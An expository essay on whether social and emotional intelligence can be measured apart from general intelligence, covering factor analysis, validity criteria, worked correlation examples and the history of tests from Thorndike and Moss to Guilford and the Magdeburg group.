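# Measuring social and emotional intelligence apart from general intelligence

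## What it takes to show that an ability is separate from general intelligence

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and act wisely in dealing with them. Emotional intelligence covers skill in perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Psychologists have been writing tests of social intelligence since the 1920s and of emotional intelligence since about 1990. People who score well on these tests often score well on ordinary intelligence tests too, so critics object that the new tests may only measure general intelligence under another name. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor that psychologists infer from the positive correlations among scores on almost all mental tests. To answer the objection, a researcher has to show from the pattern of correlations that the new test measures something other than g.

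The idea of a separate social ability goes back to Edward L. Thorndike, an educational psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article for *Harper's Monthly Magazine*, Thorndike (1920) proposed that for practical purposes it is enough to examine people for three intelligences. Abstract intelligence is the ability to understand and manage ideas and symbols, such as words, numbers and scientific laws. Mechanical intelligence is the ability to understand and manage things, such as a gun, a lathe or a boat. Social intelligence is the ability to understand and manage people, or "to act wisely in human relations".

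Thorndike claimed that a person is fairly consistent within any one of these abilities but varies widely between them. The man who succeeds as a politician would usually have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man, while the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman. Thorndike supported both claims with examples and gave no correlations. He also granted that someone notably intelligent in one respect will usually be above average in others, which makes it hard to prove that the abilities are separate.

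Thorndike also doubted that anyone could test social intelligence on paper. The army had given short written tests of abstract intelligence to nearly two million recruits, but he wrote that "convenient tests of social intelligence are hard to devise". An examiner might show a child photographs of a woman's face and ask which lady is worried. Thorndike doubted that pictures could replace real people, because social intelligence requires human beings to respond to and time to adapt the response.

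### General intelligence and the hierarchy of abilities

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that goes with variation in the other. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he attributed this to a single general factor. He thought of it as more than a statistic and, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, spoke of "mental energy".

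Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Each test has a loading on each factor, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly the two are related. When there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on g and an arithmetic test loads 0.7, and they share nothing else, their correlation should be 0.56.

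Suppose two tests of social understanding each have a loading of 0.5 on general intelligence (g). If g is all they share, they should correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). If they correlate at 0.45, g leaves 0.20 of the correlation unexplained, and a social factor might account for it. If they correlate at about 0.25, the data contain no sign of a social ability, and the tests are only rather weak measures of g.

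Decades of this kind of analysis produced the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, now the standard map of mental abilities. The model is a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge and processing speed in the middle, and narrow skills such as knowing the meanings of words at the bottom. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, a 2025 study built on the model, reports about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, and notes that researchers keep revising the list. For example, they split one former broad ability, long-term retrieval, into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency when the evidence suggested that these were distinct.

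The three psychologists behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory disagreed about g, the general factor at the top of its hierarchy of abilities. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons. John Horn regarded g as a by-product of the statistics, with no single brain mechanism behind it. John Carroll thought g might well reflect something biological, though he conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew separates psychometric g, the factor that the analysis extracts, from theoretical g, the unidentified mechanism that would produce it. Claims that social or emotional skill is separate from general intelligence can only be checked against psychometric g, so the check is the same whether Horn or Carroll was right.

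The hierarchy also helps distinguish two meanings of "separate". An ability might be unrelated to g, or it might be a broad ability, which correlates with g and with other broad abilities but also has variation of its own. Researchers usually make the second, weaker claim, and some have proposed adding emotional intelligence to the list of broad abilities.

Carroll held that a measure of intelligence should correlate at least modestly with other such measures, so an ability that has no correlation with other mental abilities is hard to call an intelligence. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, describe a study by Lee and colleagues that estimated a correlation of 0.37 between a social and an academic factor. However, a model that fixed the correlation at zero fitted the data no worse. That result favours treating the two factors as separate, though by Carroll's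 standard it leaves unclear whether the social factor is an intelligence.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Thorndike's two claims correspond to what later psychologists called convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same thing. Researchers who don't check for it risk the jingle fallacy, which is taking two things for one because they share a name. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not merely repeat what tests of something else measure. Checking for it helps prevent the jangle fallacy, which is taking one thing for two because it has two names. *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (Improbable Research, 2020) quotes the personality psychologist Jack Block's complaint that the two fallacies "waste scientific time".

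Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. They argued that every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it, and that only a table that varies both can separate them. One of their examples uses data that Mayo collected in 1956 on 166 people. He measured their intelligence and effort by both peer ratings and objective measures. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a measure agrees with itself.

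| | Intelligence, peer rating | Effort, peer rating | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, peer rating | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, peer rating | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | 0.46 | 0.29 | | |
| Effort, objective | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a table. First, the same trait measured by two methods should show a substantial correlation. The values here, 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort, look respectable. Second, those values should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. They are not clearly higher, because rated intelligence also correlates 0.46 with objectively measured effort. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but the two ratings correlate 0.66. Fourth, the traits should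 relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Two traits give little pattern to compare, but their correlation is 0.66 in the ratings and 0.10 in the objective measures, which is not encouraging.

Most of the correlation tables that Campbell and Fiske assembled showed poor validity, and the method of measurement usually influenced the results more than the trait being measured. They gave the first social intelligence test as the "classic case" of a test that failed because it correlated too highly with tests of something else.

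### How a shared method creates or hides a correlation

The gap between 0.66 and 0.10 shows how a measurement method can create a correlation. A peer who thinks well of someone tends to rate that person highly on everything, so ratings of intelligence and effort correlate even if the traits hardly do. Thorndike described this "halo effect", also in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63, which he considered unreasonable.

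If a test of social understanding and a test of reasoning both consist of printed multiple-choice questions, then reading skill, practice with tests and motivation to do well raise scores on both. A separate ability may then look like general intelligence. Kang and colleagues report that the early social tests, which were mostly paper-and-pencil, correlated more with academic tests than with one another. The shared format could explain the overlap with academic tests, but not the weak agreement among the social tests themselves.

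Measuring the two traits with different methods causes the opposite error. According to Kang and colleagues, the few early studies that found social intelligence to be distinct had often compared questionnaires about one's own social skill with academic tests that had right and wrong answers. The correlation may have been low because describing oneself and solving problems are different activities. Ability tests also aim to measure maximal performance, or what a person can do when trying their best, while questionnaires mostly ask about typical performance, or what the person usually does. A low correlation between a questionnaire and an IQ test is therefore weak evidence for a new ability.

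It isn't always obvious what should count as method. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, stress that what one researcher treats as a nuisance may be what another wants to study, a point Campbell and Fiske had already made. Verbal skill, for example, may distort a written test of social understanding. But much of dealing with people is talking to them, so removing everything verbal may remove part of the ability.

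### Correcting for unreliable tests

Random error also hides correlations. Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that is not random error, and two noisy tests will correlate weakly even if they measure exactly the same thing. Spearman worked on this problem in 1904, and the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

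corrected r = r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

A social test can look distinct from g simply because it is unreliable. Suppose it correlates 0.47 with an IQ test, and the reliabilities of the two tests are 0.5 and 0.9. To correct for unreliability, we divide 0.47 by the square root of 0.5 × 0.9, which gives about 0.70. The tests appear to share 22% of their variation before the correction and 49% after it. If the social test's reliability were 0.3, the same 0.47 would correct to about 0.90, and there would be little reason to speak of two abilities.

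*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, a review of the evidence on IQ and work, cites Borsboom and Mellenbergh's objection that a correlation corrected for unreliability assumes that the test measures the intended construct, which is what it should prove. The correction removes only random error. If a test of social insight consistently measures reading speed instead, its reliability will still be high, and the correction will not reveal the problem. Marsh and colleagues therefore keep the logic of Campbell and Fiske's table but fill it with correlations between factors, estimating each factor from several items to remove random error before comparing traits and methods.

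### Incremental validity

A new test may also earn its place by predicting something. Incremental validity is the improvement in predicting an outcome, such as job performance, when a researcher adds the test to established predictors. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors jointly account for. With two predictors,

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

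where r₁ is the correlation of the first predictor with the outcome, r₂ that of the second, and r₁₂ the correlation between the predictors.

Suppose IQ correlates 0.5 with an outcome and a new social test correlates 0.3 with it. IQ alone gives an R² of 0.25. If the social test correlates 0.5 with IQ, the two together give an R² of (0.25 + 0.09 − 0.15) / 0.75, or about 0.253, so the social test adds about 0.003, a third of one percent of the variation in the outcome. If it correlates only 0.2 with IQ, R² is 0.28 / 0.96, or about 0.292, and the gain is about 0.04. The social test correlates 0.3 with the outcome in both cases, so that correlation alone doesn't show whether the test is worth giving.

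A gain in R² above zero does not prove that the new test measures a separate ability. If two tests measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, and the trait itself correlates 0.5 with the outcome, then each test will correlate about 0.45 with the outcome and 0.8 with the other test. By the formula, the second test adds 0.022 to R², several times what the social test added in the first example, although it measures nothing new. R² rises because the average of two noisy measurements of a trait is more accurate than either one alone.

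Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, calculated how often this misleads researchers. Researchers often argue that two tests must measure different things if each significantly predicts an outcome while controlling for the other. With the values just given and a sample of 300 people, they would wrongly find two constructs more than 65% of the time. Larger samples make this error more likely because they give the analysis more power to detect the spurious contribution. Westfall and Yarkoni mention the case for using emotional intelligence measures to predict job performance as one of the claims that rest on controlling for other predictors in this way.

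Their remedy is structural equation modelling, which estimates the factors behind the scores and explicitly models measurement error. They tried it on 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires with overlapping scales and had reported how often they did things in 60 categories of behaviour. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' versions of the same trait, such as extraversion, each seemed to predict many behaviours independently of the other. In the structural models, those separate contributions almost vanished for the three traits that the questionnaires define alike. Honesty-humility, which only one questionnaire measures, predicted some behaviours under both methods.

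## The George Washington Social Intelligence Test and the studies that followed it

The psychologist Fred Moss wrote the George Washington Social Intelligence Test at George Washington University in the 1920s with Thelma Hunt and other colleagues. Campbell and Fiske later chose it as their classic example of a failed test. Moss and Hunt defined social intelligence as "the ability to get along with others", which is a matter of behaviour, but they tried to measure it with written questions.

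The Harvard Crimson reported in *Harvard Graduate Held Up in George Washington Test As a Drunkard* (1925) that 1,200 students at the university had just taken the test. Moss had already tried it in several thousand cases while selecting policemen, and now hoped to learn which students were good mixers and would get ahead in life. One question described a Harvard graduate who works as caretaker of a small playground. Students had to underline the most likely explanation: that he drinks or takes drugs, that he is unusually fond of children, that he cannot adjust to a position of responsibility, or that he is "a moron".

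The newspaper did not print the official answer, but a student could find it by knowing what people in 1925 thought of Harvard graduates and caretakers, without any skill in dealing with either. The graduate is also invented, so there is no fact to check an answer against, and the scoring key could only record what the people who wrote the test believed.

Moss and his colleagues published the test in 1927 and revised it into the 1950s. Moss and Hunt's 1927 *Scientific American* article, *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, mentions the scores of 7,000 people in its subtitle. *Social Intelligence* (Weis and Süß, 2005) describes the five parts of the revised short form.

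| Part | What the test-taker does |
|---|---|
| Judgment in Social Situations | Finds a solution to a social problem |
| Memory for Names and Faces | Studies photographs, then picks them out of a larger set |
| Observation of Human Behavior | Marks statements about how people behave true or false |
| Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words | Chooses which of four emotions or mental states a remark expresses |
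| Sense of Humor | Picks the best ending for a joke |

Each part had right and wrong answers, and the points from all parts made up a total score. According to *Social Intelligence* (Kihlstrom and Cantor, 2012), earlier editions also had parts on facial expressions and social information. After Moss and his colleagues dropped the facial expressions, the photographs in the memory part were the main material that did not require reading.

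### The overlap with general intelligence

Hunt tried to validate the test in 1928 by comparing scores with people's occupational status, the number of extracurricular activities students took part in, and supervisors' ratings of how well employees got along with others. She also reported that the total score correlated 0.54 with the university's Mental Alertness Test, an early IQ test, so the two tests shared about 29% of their variation. If each had a reliability of 0.8 (an assumption for illustration), the correlation corrected for measurement error would be about 0.68 and the shared variation about 46%.

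That figure did not settle whether the test measured a separate ability, since the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model also correlate with general intelligence. Hunt's evidence of validity did not settle it either, because people with high IQs also tend to reach higher-status occupations. The evidence needed was that the parts of the social test had something in common that they did not share with the IQ test.

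In 1936 Robert L. Thorndike, Edward Thorndike's son, who was then working at George Washington University, ran a factor analysis on the parts of the Social Intelligence Test and the Mental Alertness Test together. Kihlstrom and Cantor report that the social parts loaded highly on the same general factor as the parts of the Mental Alertness Test. In 1939 Herbert Woodrow ran a factor analysis on a much larger battery of mental tests, which gave a social factor more chances to appear, and he found none.

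In 1937 Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the research on the test and concluded that it depended so much on handling words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence swamped any differences in social intelligence. On their account, the test could not detect a social ability, but one might still exist.

Later validation studies supported the same conclusion. Weis and Süß report correlations of up to 0.70 between the test and verbal measures of academic intelligence. They also found no sign that it agreed with other measures of social intelligence, so the test lacked convergent as well as discriminant validity. A high correlation with IQ need not invalidate a test if it also agrees closely with other tests of the ability it is meant to measure.

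### Vocabulary and reading

Most of the test required people to read a short text and choose among written answers. In the part on the mental states behind words, someone who easily spots contempt in a face may still lose points for not knowing how "contempt" differs from "scorn", while someone with a large vocabulary may do well by matching phrases to definitions. The score therefore partly reflects vocabulary, which is one of the best single indicators of general intelligence.

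Vocabulary is probably only part of the explanation. According to 1996 work by Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer, which Weis and Süß cite, a social task resembles an academic one more closely when the social information contradicts what people expect, the material is unfamiliar and the task is highly structured. Weis and Süß argue that written tests meet all three conditions. In a conversation, people perceive tone of voice, facial expression and posture together, whereas a written description presents them one at a time, in an order the writer chose. People seldom meet social situations in that form, so they have to reason through the description much as they would through a problem on an IQ test.

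If social intelligence tests overlap with IQ because they rely on words, tests with pictures or recordings should overlap less. The evidence is mixed. Barnes and Sternberg (1989) showed people photographs of pairs of people and asked whether each pair were in a relationship or were strangers. Scores correlated significantly with questionnaires on social competence but not with academic tests, as expected if social intelligence is a separate ability. An earlier study with similar tasks, by Sternberg and Smith (1985), was less successful. Social tests that do not rely on words also do not necessarily agree with each other. Davies, Stankov and Roberts (1998) found a correlation of −0.09 between a videotaped test of social perception and a test of recognising emotion in faces.

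### The verdicts of Wechsler, Cronbach and Landy

By 1960 the leading figures in mental testing had largely given up on the idea of a separate social intelligence. David Wechsler, who created the most widely used adult intelligence test, held that social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations. Some psychologists thought one task in his test, arranging pictures into a story, measured social understanding, but Wechsler saw no need for a separate ability behind it. Lee Cronbach concluded in the 1960 edition of his standard textbook on psychological testing that after some fifty years of occasional research, social intelligence was still undefined and unmeasured.

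Wechsler's objection is that the mind has only one ability to measure, whereas Cronbach's is to the research, so better research could answer it. Cronbach did change his view of at least some of the evidence. The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan, who built social tests in J. P. Guilford's research programme during the 1960s, recalls that in 1970 Cronbach accepted at least one of the programme's social factors as clearly unique.

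The harshest judgement of the early research came from the industrial psychologist Frank Landy, whose *History, Her Story* calls the work from 1920 to the early 1960s "a largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with a popular but badly conceived test. He objects that psychologists had a test before they had a theory of what it should measure, and then spent decades correlating it with whatever else was available. When a test built this way correlates with IQ, nobody can tell whether there is no separate social ability or the questions were badly chosen.

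Kang and colleagues list later attempts to divide social intelligence into components. These attempts, like the George Washington test, were not based on an explicit theory. The components range from role-taking and moral judgement to warmth, openness to new experience and social anxiety, and several are attitudes or personality traits. Researchers who start from different lists will build tests that measure different things, so some of the weak agreement among social tests is unsurprising.

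### Keating, Ford and Tisak, and Marlowe

Daniel Keating's 1978 study was a more careful attempt because he used three tests for each domain. The social intelligence tests were written, and the academic tests were a mix of verbal and nonverbal. The social tests correlated no more with one another than with the academic tests, and he found no coherent structure in a factor analysis.

Keating also compared how well the tests predicted social functioning, and the social tests had no advantage. Weis and Süß describe his measure of social functioning as reports from peers, while Kang and colleagues describe it as an index of social maturity derived from the California Psychological Inventory, a personality questionnaire. If Kang and colleagues are right, Keating was testing whether people who understand others well also describe themselves as mature, which is a weak test of any social ability.

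Martin Ford and Marie Tisak took a different approach in 1983 by observing behaviour. Judges watched people in an interview and rated whether they spoke effectively, responded appropriately and used suitable body language. Ford and Tisak also collected descriptions of each person's social skills, from the person and from others, along with academic test results. The social measures correlated more with one another than with the academic ones and formed a separate factor. They explained 18% of the variation in the interview ratings, and the academic tests explained 13%.

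How much the social measures add to the academic ones also depends on the correlation between the two sets, so the two percentages alone do not show it. If each set is treated as a single score and the two scores correlate 0.3, the formula for R² gives a joint share of about 24% of the variance, about 11 percentage points more than the academic tests explain alone. If they correlate 0.7, the joint share is about 19% and the gain is about 6 points. Either gain would be worth having, but some of it may be a halo effect if acquaintances and interview judges both gave high marks to people who make a good impression.

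Kang and colleagues count Ford and Tisak's study and a 1986 study by Herbert Marlowe among those that measured social and academic intelligence by different methods. Marlowe's components of social intelligence were prosocial attitudes, empathy, social skills, emotionality and social anxiety, and several of these are closer to personality than to ability. Ford and Tisak's study is more convincing because the interview gave evidence of what people did.

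Other researchers also used staged encounters, with uneven results. Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward (1984) asked people to play a doctor interviewing a patient, and found few substantial correlations between performance and academic tests. Some correlations were negative, meaning that people with higher academic scores tended to do worse in the interview. Stricker and Rock (1990) showed a video of an employee talking to a superior and asked people to answer aloud in the superior's place or to write down what was going on. Correlations among the study's social measures ranged from −0.08 to 0.37. The written descriptions correlated 0.30 with a verbal test, so writing about even a filmed scene drew partly on verbal ability.

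Staged encounters thus solved one of the old test's problems, its close overlap with IQ, but not the other. If different measures of social skill hardly agree, their low correlations with IQ show only that each measures something other than IQ, not that they all measure the same thing.

### The studies of Day and colleagues

Jeanne Day and her colleagues at the University of Notre Dame addressed both problems in a series of studies between 1995 and 2000. They measured several social and several academic abilities, each by more than one method. They analyzed the results with confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which tests belong to which factor and check how well that model reproduces the observed correlations. Two abilities are statistically distinct if a model that merges them fits clearly worse than one that keeps them separate.

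Kang, Day and colleagues summarise the model comparisons from three of these studies. Six models merged social abilities with each other, such as social inference with social insight, and only one did better than keeping the abilities separate. Four models merged a social ability with an academic one, and only one was acceptable. That model, from a 1997 study by Jones and Day, combined social knowledge with academic problem solving, although Wong, Day and colleagues had distinguished the two in 1995 using different measures. None of the three models that put all the abilities on a single factor fitted the data.

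These results are good evidence against Wechsler's view that there is only one ability. They also show that social intelligence is probably several abilities. But abilities can be statistically distinct and still closely related. Correlations among the social abilities ranged from 0.30 to 0.63, while those between social and academic abilities ranged from 0.13 to 0.79. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, the first set should be clearly higher than the second, but its range falls entirely within the second's. Two factors that correlate 0.79 share 62% of their variation, even if a model that merges them fits worse.

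In 2000, Lee, Wong, Day and colleagues took the distinction between fluid ability and crystallized ability, or acquired knowledge, from research on academic intelligence and applied it to social intelligence. They measured fluid and crystallized forms of both academic and social intelligence and tested whether the two forms of each shared a higher-order factor. They estimated the correlation between the two higher-order factors at 0.37, but a model with that correlation set to zero did not fit significantly worse.

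Day and her colleagues preferred the model with a zero correlation because it is simpler. That is a standard rule, but it favours zero whenever the data are too weak to rule it out. The estimate of 0.37 was statistically significant on its own, but the comparison of models did not count against a zero correlation. When two tests of the same question disagree like this, the most likely explanation is that the evidence is borderline, and a larger sample could have settled the question.

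The social factor in this study was also fairly weak. The fluid and crystallized forms of social intelligence each loaded 0.50 on it when the model allowed it to correlate with the academic factor, and 0.37 when it did not. Multiplying the loadings, as in the earlier examples, implies that the two forms correlate only 0.25 or 0.14 with each other. The corresponding academic loadings of 0.60 and 0.52 imply correlations of 0.36 and 0.27. Setting the link with academic intelligence to zero therefore also weakens the social factor.

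### Too high or too low

Critics can object to both kinds of result. When a test correlates highly with IQ, as Moss's did, they say that there is no new ability. When the correlation is near zero, as in the preferred model of Lee and colleagues, they can use Carroll's standard to argue that the new ability is not an intelligence. The test might instead measure a personality trait or a learned skill, or it might measure an ability badly.

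A social intelligence test can correlate with IQ without duplicating an IQ test. A correlation of 0.37 means the two share 14% of their variation, which is modest, as Carroll required, and leaves most of the variation in social scores to be explained by something else. But psychologists have not agreed on how high or low the correlation can be. The correlation is also not enough by itself, because a test of almost anything can be made to correlate 0.37 with IQ by adding some reasoning questions. The remaining variation has to reflect a social ability, which can be shown only if different social tests correlate with one another or predict how people deal with others.

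One could also give up the comparison with IQ. Kihlstrom and Cantor treat social intelligence as the knowledge about people and situations that someone brings to social life. On this view, it makes little sense to rank people on a single scale of social intelligence, just as one would not rank them by how much they know about everything. This avoids the dilemma but drops the claim that interested Thorndike, that people differ in a measurable ability.

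### The Magdeburg tests

Susanne Weis and Heinz-Martin Süß, at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, kept the claim that social intelligence is separate from general intelligence and tried to build better tests of it. They limit social intelligence to mental performance, excluding behaviour, and divide it into social understanding (working out what another person feels, thinks or intends), social memory (remembering information about people), social perception (noticing social signals quickly) and social creativity.

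Weis (2008) explains in *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* that the test material came from friends and relatives of the researchers, who let them record their lives with camcorders, voice recorders and cameras. The researchers tested each ability, such as understanding, with text, sound, pictures and video. If people who do well on the text version also do well on the video version, reading skill is unlikely to explain their scores. Weis also measured baseline speed for the perception tasks, which helps to separate people who notice social signals quickly from people who are quick in general.

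Using real people also gave the researchers a better answer to the problem of the Harvard caretaker, because they could score a judgement by comparing it with what the person in the recording had reported feeling or thinking. This method is called target scoring. But people may not know or admit what they feel, and test-takers who assume that everyone is like them will score well whenever the person on the screen is like them. Weis examined how such similarity affects scores, and also examined alternative scoring methods.

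Weis and Süß published a multitrait-multimethod study in 2007 that measured social understanding, social memory and social knowledge with written, pictorial and video tests. They found that the three abilities were separable from one another and from academic intelligence. This was a better result than Moss, Hunt or Keating had obtained, and it did not depend on questionnaires. However, it came from the group that built the tests, and it concerns only the first half of Edward Thorndike's definition, since a person can read a stranger on video accurately and still handle that stranger badly in conversation.

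## Guilford's tests of understanding other people and the dispute over factor rotation

Four decades before the Magdeburg study, J. P. Guilford's group at the University of Southern California also tried to test social understanding without relying on reading skill, using photographs, cartoons and taped voices. Guilford had directed research on aptitude tests for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War, and from 1949 he ran a long project on mental abilities, funded mainly by the Office of Naval Research. In 1965 his group reported six separate abilities for understanding other people. The claim depended on rotation, a step in factor analysis that leaves many choices to the researcher. Critics argued that the way Guilford made those choices could have confirmed almost any theory.

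### The Structure of Intellect model

Guilford did not believe in general intelligence. Guilford (1967), in *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, argued that one genuine zero correlation between two intellectual tests is enough to disprove a factor common to all of them. In place of g he proposed the Structure of Intellect model, which classifies every ability in three ways:

- The operation is what a person does with information. Guilford listed cognition (recognizing or understanding it), memory, divergent production (generating many different answers), convergent production (finding the one right answer) and evaluation.
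- The content is the kind of information. It can be figural (shapes and images), symbolic (letters and numbers), semantic (meanings) or behavioral.
- The product is the form the information takes: units, classes, relations, systems, transformations or implications.

Guilford's model combines five operations, four contents and six products to give 120 abilities. A vocabulary test, for example, measures the cognition of semantic units. Behavioral content is information, mostly nonverbal, about the moods, intentions and thoughts of other people and ourselves. Thirty of the 120 abilities involve behavioral content, whereas Thorndike had proposed a single social intelligence.

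Guilford added behavioral content to the model in 1958 "on purely logical grounds", since nobody had yet found a factor of that kind. Thorndike's proposal was one of his reasons. The group would then choose an empty cell in the model, write tests to fit it, and see whether a factor analysis produced the missing ability. The researchers therefore knew which factors they hoped to find before they analyzed the data. By 1967 Guilford counted 82 abilities as demonstrated.

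### Photographs, cartoons and voices

Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille, a son of the film director Cecil B. DeMille, worked on the six abilities that combine cognition with behavioral content. Over five years they made 23 tests and put them through many rounds of pretesting. They mostly avoided asking people to name an expression, because that would have tested vocabulary. Guilford and Hoepfner (1966), in *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, describe tests for each of the six abilities, including these:

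| Product | Test | What the test-taker does |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Faces | Finds the man's face that expresses the same feeling as a given woman's face |
| Classes | Expression Grouping | Finds the expression that belongs with a given group of expressions |
| Relations | Social Relations | Looks at two faces turned toward each other and chooses what one person is saying |
| Systems | Missing Pictures | Fills the gap in a story told in photographs |
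| Transformations | Social Translations | Finds the pair of people between whom a remark would change its meaning |
| Implications | Cartoon Predictions | Chooses the scene that is most likely to come next |

In one item of the Social Translations test, a parent tells a child, "I don't think so." The test-taker has to decide where the same words would mean something different: teacher to student, student to teacher, or one student to another. The keyed answer is student to teacher, because a student who says this to a teacher is challenging authority, while a parent or teacher who says it is overruling someone. All test-takers know the words, so a large vocabulary is little help.

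An item from another test, Facial Situations, pairs a photograph of a woman who looks aloof with one of a man who looks pleased. The test-taker chooses between three explanations: he has finally found a job, they are watching a beauty contest, or the water is too cold for swimming. The keyed answer is the beauty contest. The two photographs come from separate series, so the key can only reflect what the test's designers expected of men and women in the 1960s. The question about the Harvard caretaker in the George Washington test has the same weakness.

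The tests that relied on sound were less successful. In Sound Meaning, test takers heard groups of sighs, moans and whistles and had to say what they had in common, but the test's reliability was only about 0.30. In Reflections, they had to say what a client had meant by a remark to a counselor. People found it too hard in print, so the researchers also played the remarks on tape, and the tone of voice helped a lot. Even so, the scores depended on a verbal ability as much as on the behavioral one.

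### Six factors and their link to verbal ability

O'Sullivan, Guilford and de Mille gave 47 tests to eleventh-grade students. Some tests measured established abilities, such as vocabulary and reasoning, so that the analysis could show whether the new tests measured anything else. In 1965 the researchers reported that the new tests did, and that all six predicted factors had appeared.

The researchers found six factors. O'Sullivan herself recalled five when writing forty years later, but the earlier accounts all give six, and the 1975 article she cites for her figure is titled *Six Factors of Behavioral Cognition*. The researchers also published six of their 23 tests.

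The evidence for the six factors was uneven. All five tests of transformations worked more or less as the researchers intended. They also had three tests of implications, which Guilford considered the minimum for any factor, but only Cartoon Predictions was a strong and pure measure. Cartoon Implications, written for the same ability, depended more on understanding the whole scene and so loaded mainly on the systems factor.

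Guilford reported that Social Relations, whose answers are written statements, did not load notably on any of the semantic factors in the analysis. If so, the researchers had solved the main problem of the George Washington test. But Hoepfner (1973), in *The Validity of Tests of Social Intelligence*, concluded from two later validation studies of the group's tests that people with high verbal intelligence could do well without needing any behavioral intelligence. Some people with lower intelligence also scored very high, which suggests there were two ways to reach the right answers. A high score therefore did not show which ability a person had used.

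Hoepfner also reported that the behavioral tests correlated about 0.50 with grades in various junior college courses, roughly the correlation usually found for intelligence tests. This suggests that the tests are useful, but it casts some doubt on the claim that they measure something separate from general intelligence, because academic tests predict course grades better than any other outcome. The correlation does not show that the behavioral tests have incremental validity over an IQ test.

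These results are hard to reconcile with the clean separation from verbal ability in the 1965 analysis. That separation may have resulted partly from how the factors were rotated.

### Why a factor solution can be turned

A factor analysis does not produce a unique set of loadings. Each test can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the factors as the axes and the test's loadings as its coordinates. With more than one factor, the implied correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. If the researcher rotates the axes without moving the points, every loading changes but the implied correlations stay the same.

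Suppose an analysis of three tests yields two factors, and the researcher turns the axes by 45 degrees. Each new loading on the first factor is the sum of the two old loadings times 0.707, and each new loading on the second is their difference times 0.707. (The second axis has also been flipped to make its loadings positive, which has no effect on the fit.)

| Test | Factor 1 before | Factor 2 before | Factor 1 after | Factor 2 after |
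|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Before the rotation, the implied correlation between A and C is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.48. After it, the correlation is 0.85 × 0.57 + 0 × 0.42, which is also 0.48. The other two correlations don't change either, but the two solutions suggest very different interpretations. In the first, all three tests load 0.6 or 0.7 on one factor, which looks like general intelligence. In the second, there is no general factor. A and B each measure only one of two separate abilities, and C draws on both.

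Rotating two factors means choosing one angle. With more factors, the axes can turn separately in the plane of each pair, so m factors have m(m − 1)/2 free angles, which is 3 for three factors and 105 for 15.

Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing among the solutions. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed looking for "simple structure", in which each test loads highly on few factors and close to zero on the rest. He also proposed avoiding negative loadings. Guilford mostly followed him. In a worked example with nine tests, every test initially loaded on the first factor. Guilford then made a series of rotations, starting with one of about 45 degrees, and obtained three separate factors: perceptual speed, mechanical knowledge and verbal comprehension.

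Rotation also affects the interpretation of early research on social intelligence. Guilford objected that Robert Thorndike, in his 1936 analysis of the George Washington test, had extracted three factors but never rotated them. Before rotation, the first factor lies close to the average of all the tests, so it usually looks general. Guilford thought he could see signs in Thorndike's figures that the social parts of the test measured something distinct. His objection was fair, but the lack of rotation doesn't prove that there was a social factor.

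In the example above, A and B do not correlate, so it makes sense to treat them as separate abilities. Guilford believed that many real mental tests were also uncorrelated. A later reanalysis of his data attributed the near-zero correlations to errors of method and found positive ones after correcting for them. Many of his subjects were Air Force personnel whom the service had already selected for ability, and correlations shrink when a sample leaves out people with low scores.

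### Rotating toward a target

Guilford admitted that subjective decisions about rotation were undesirable, but he thought that strictly following simple structure could mislead a psychologist. He sometimes used what he already knew or suspected about the tests to decide where to place the axes. Chan (1968) notes in *Cognitive Behavioural Products of the Structure of Intellect Model*, a McGill University thesis, that Guilford had also adopted a more systematic method of rotating toward a target.

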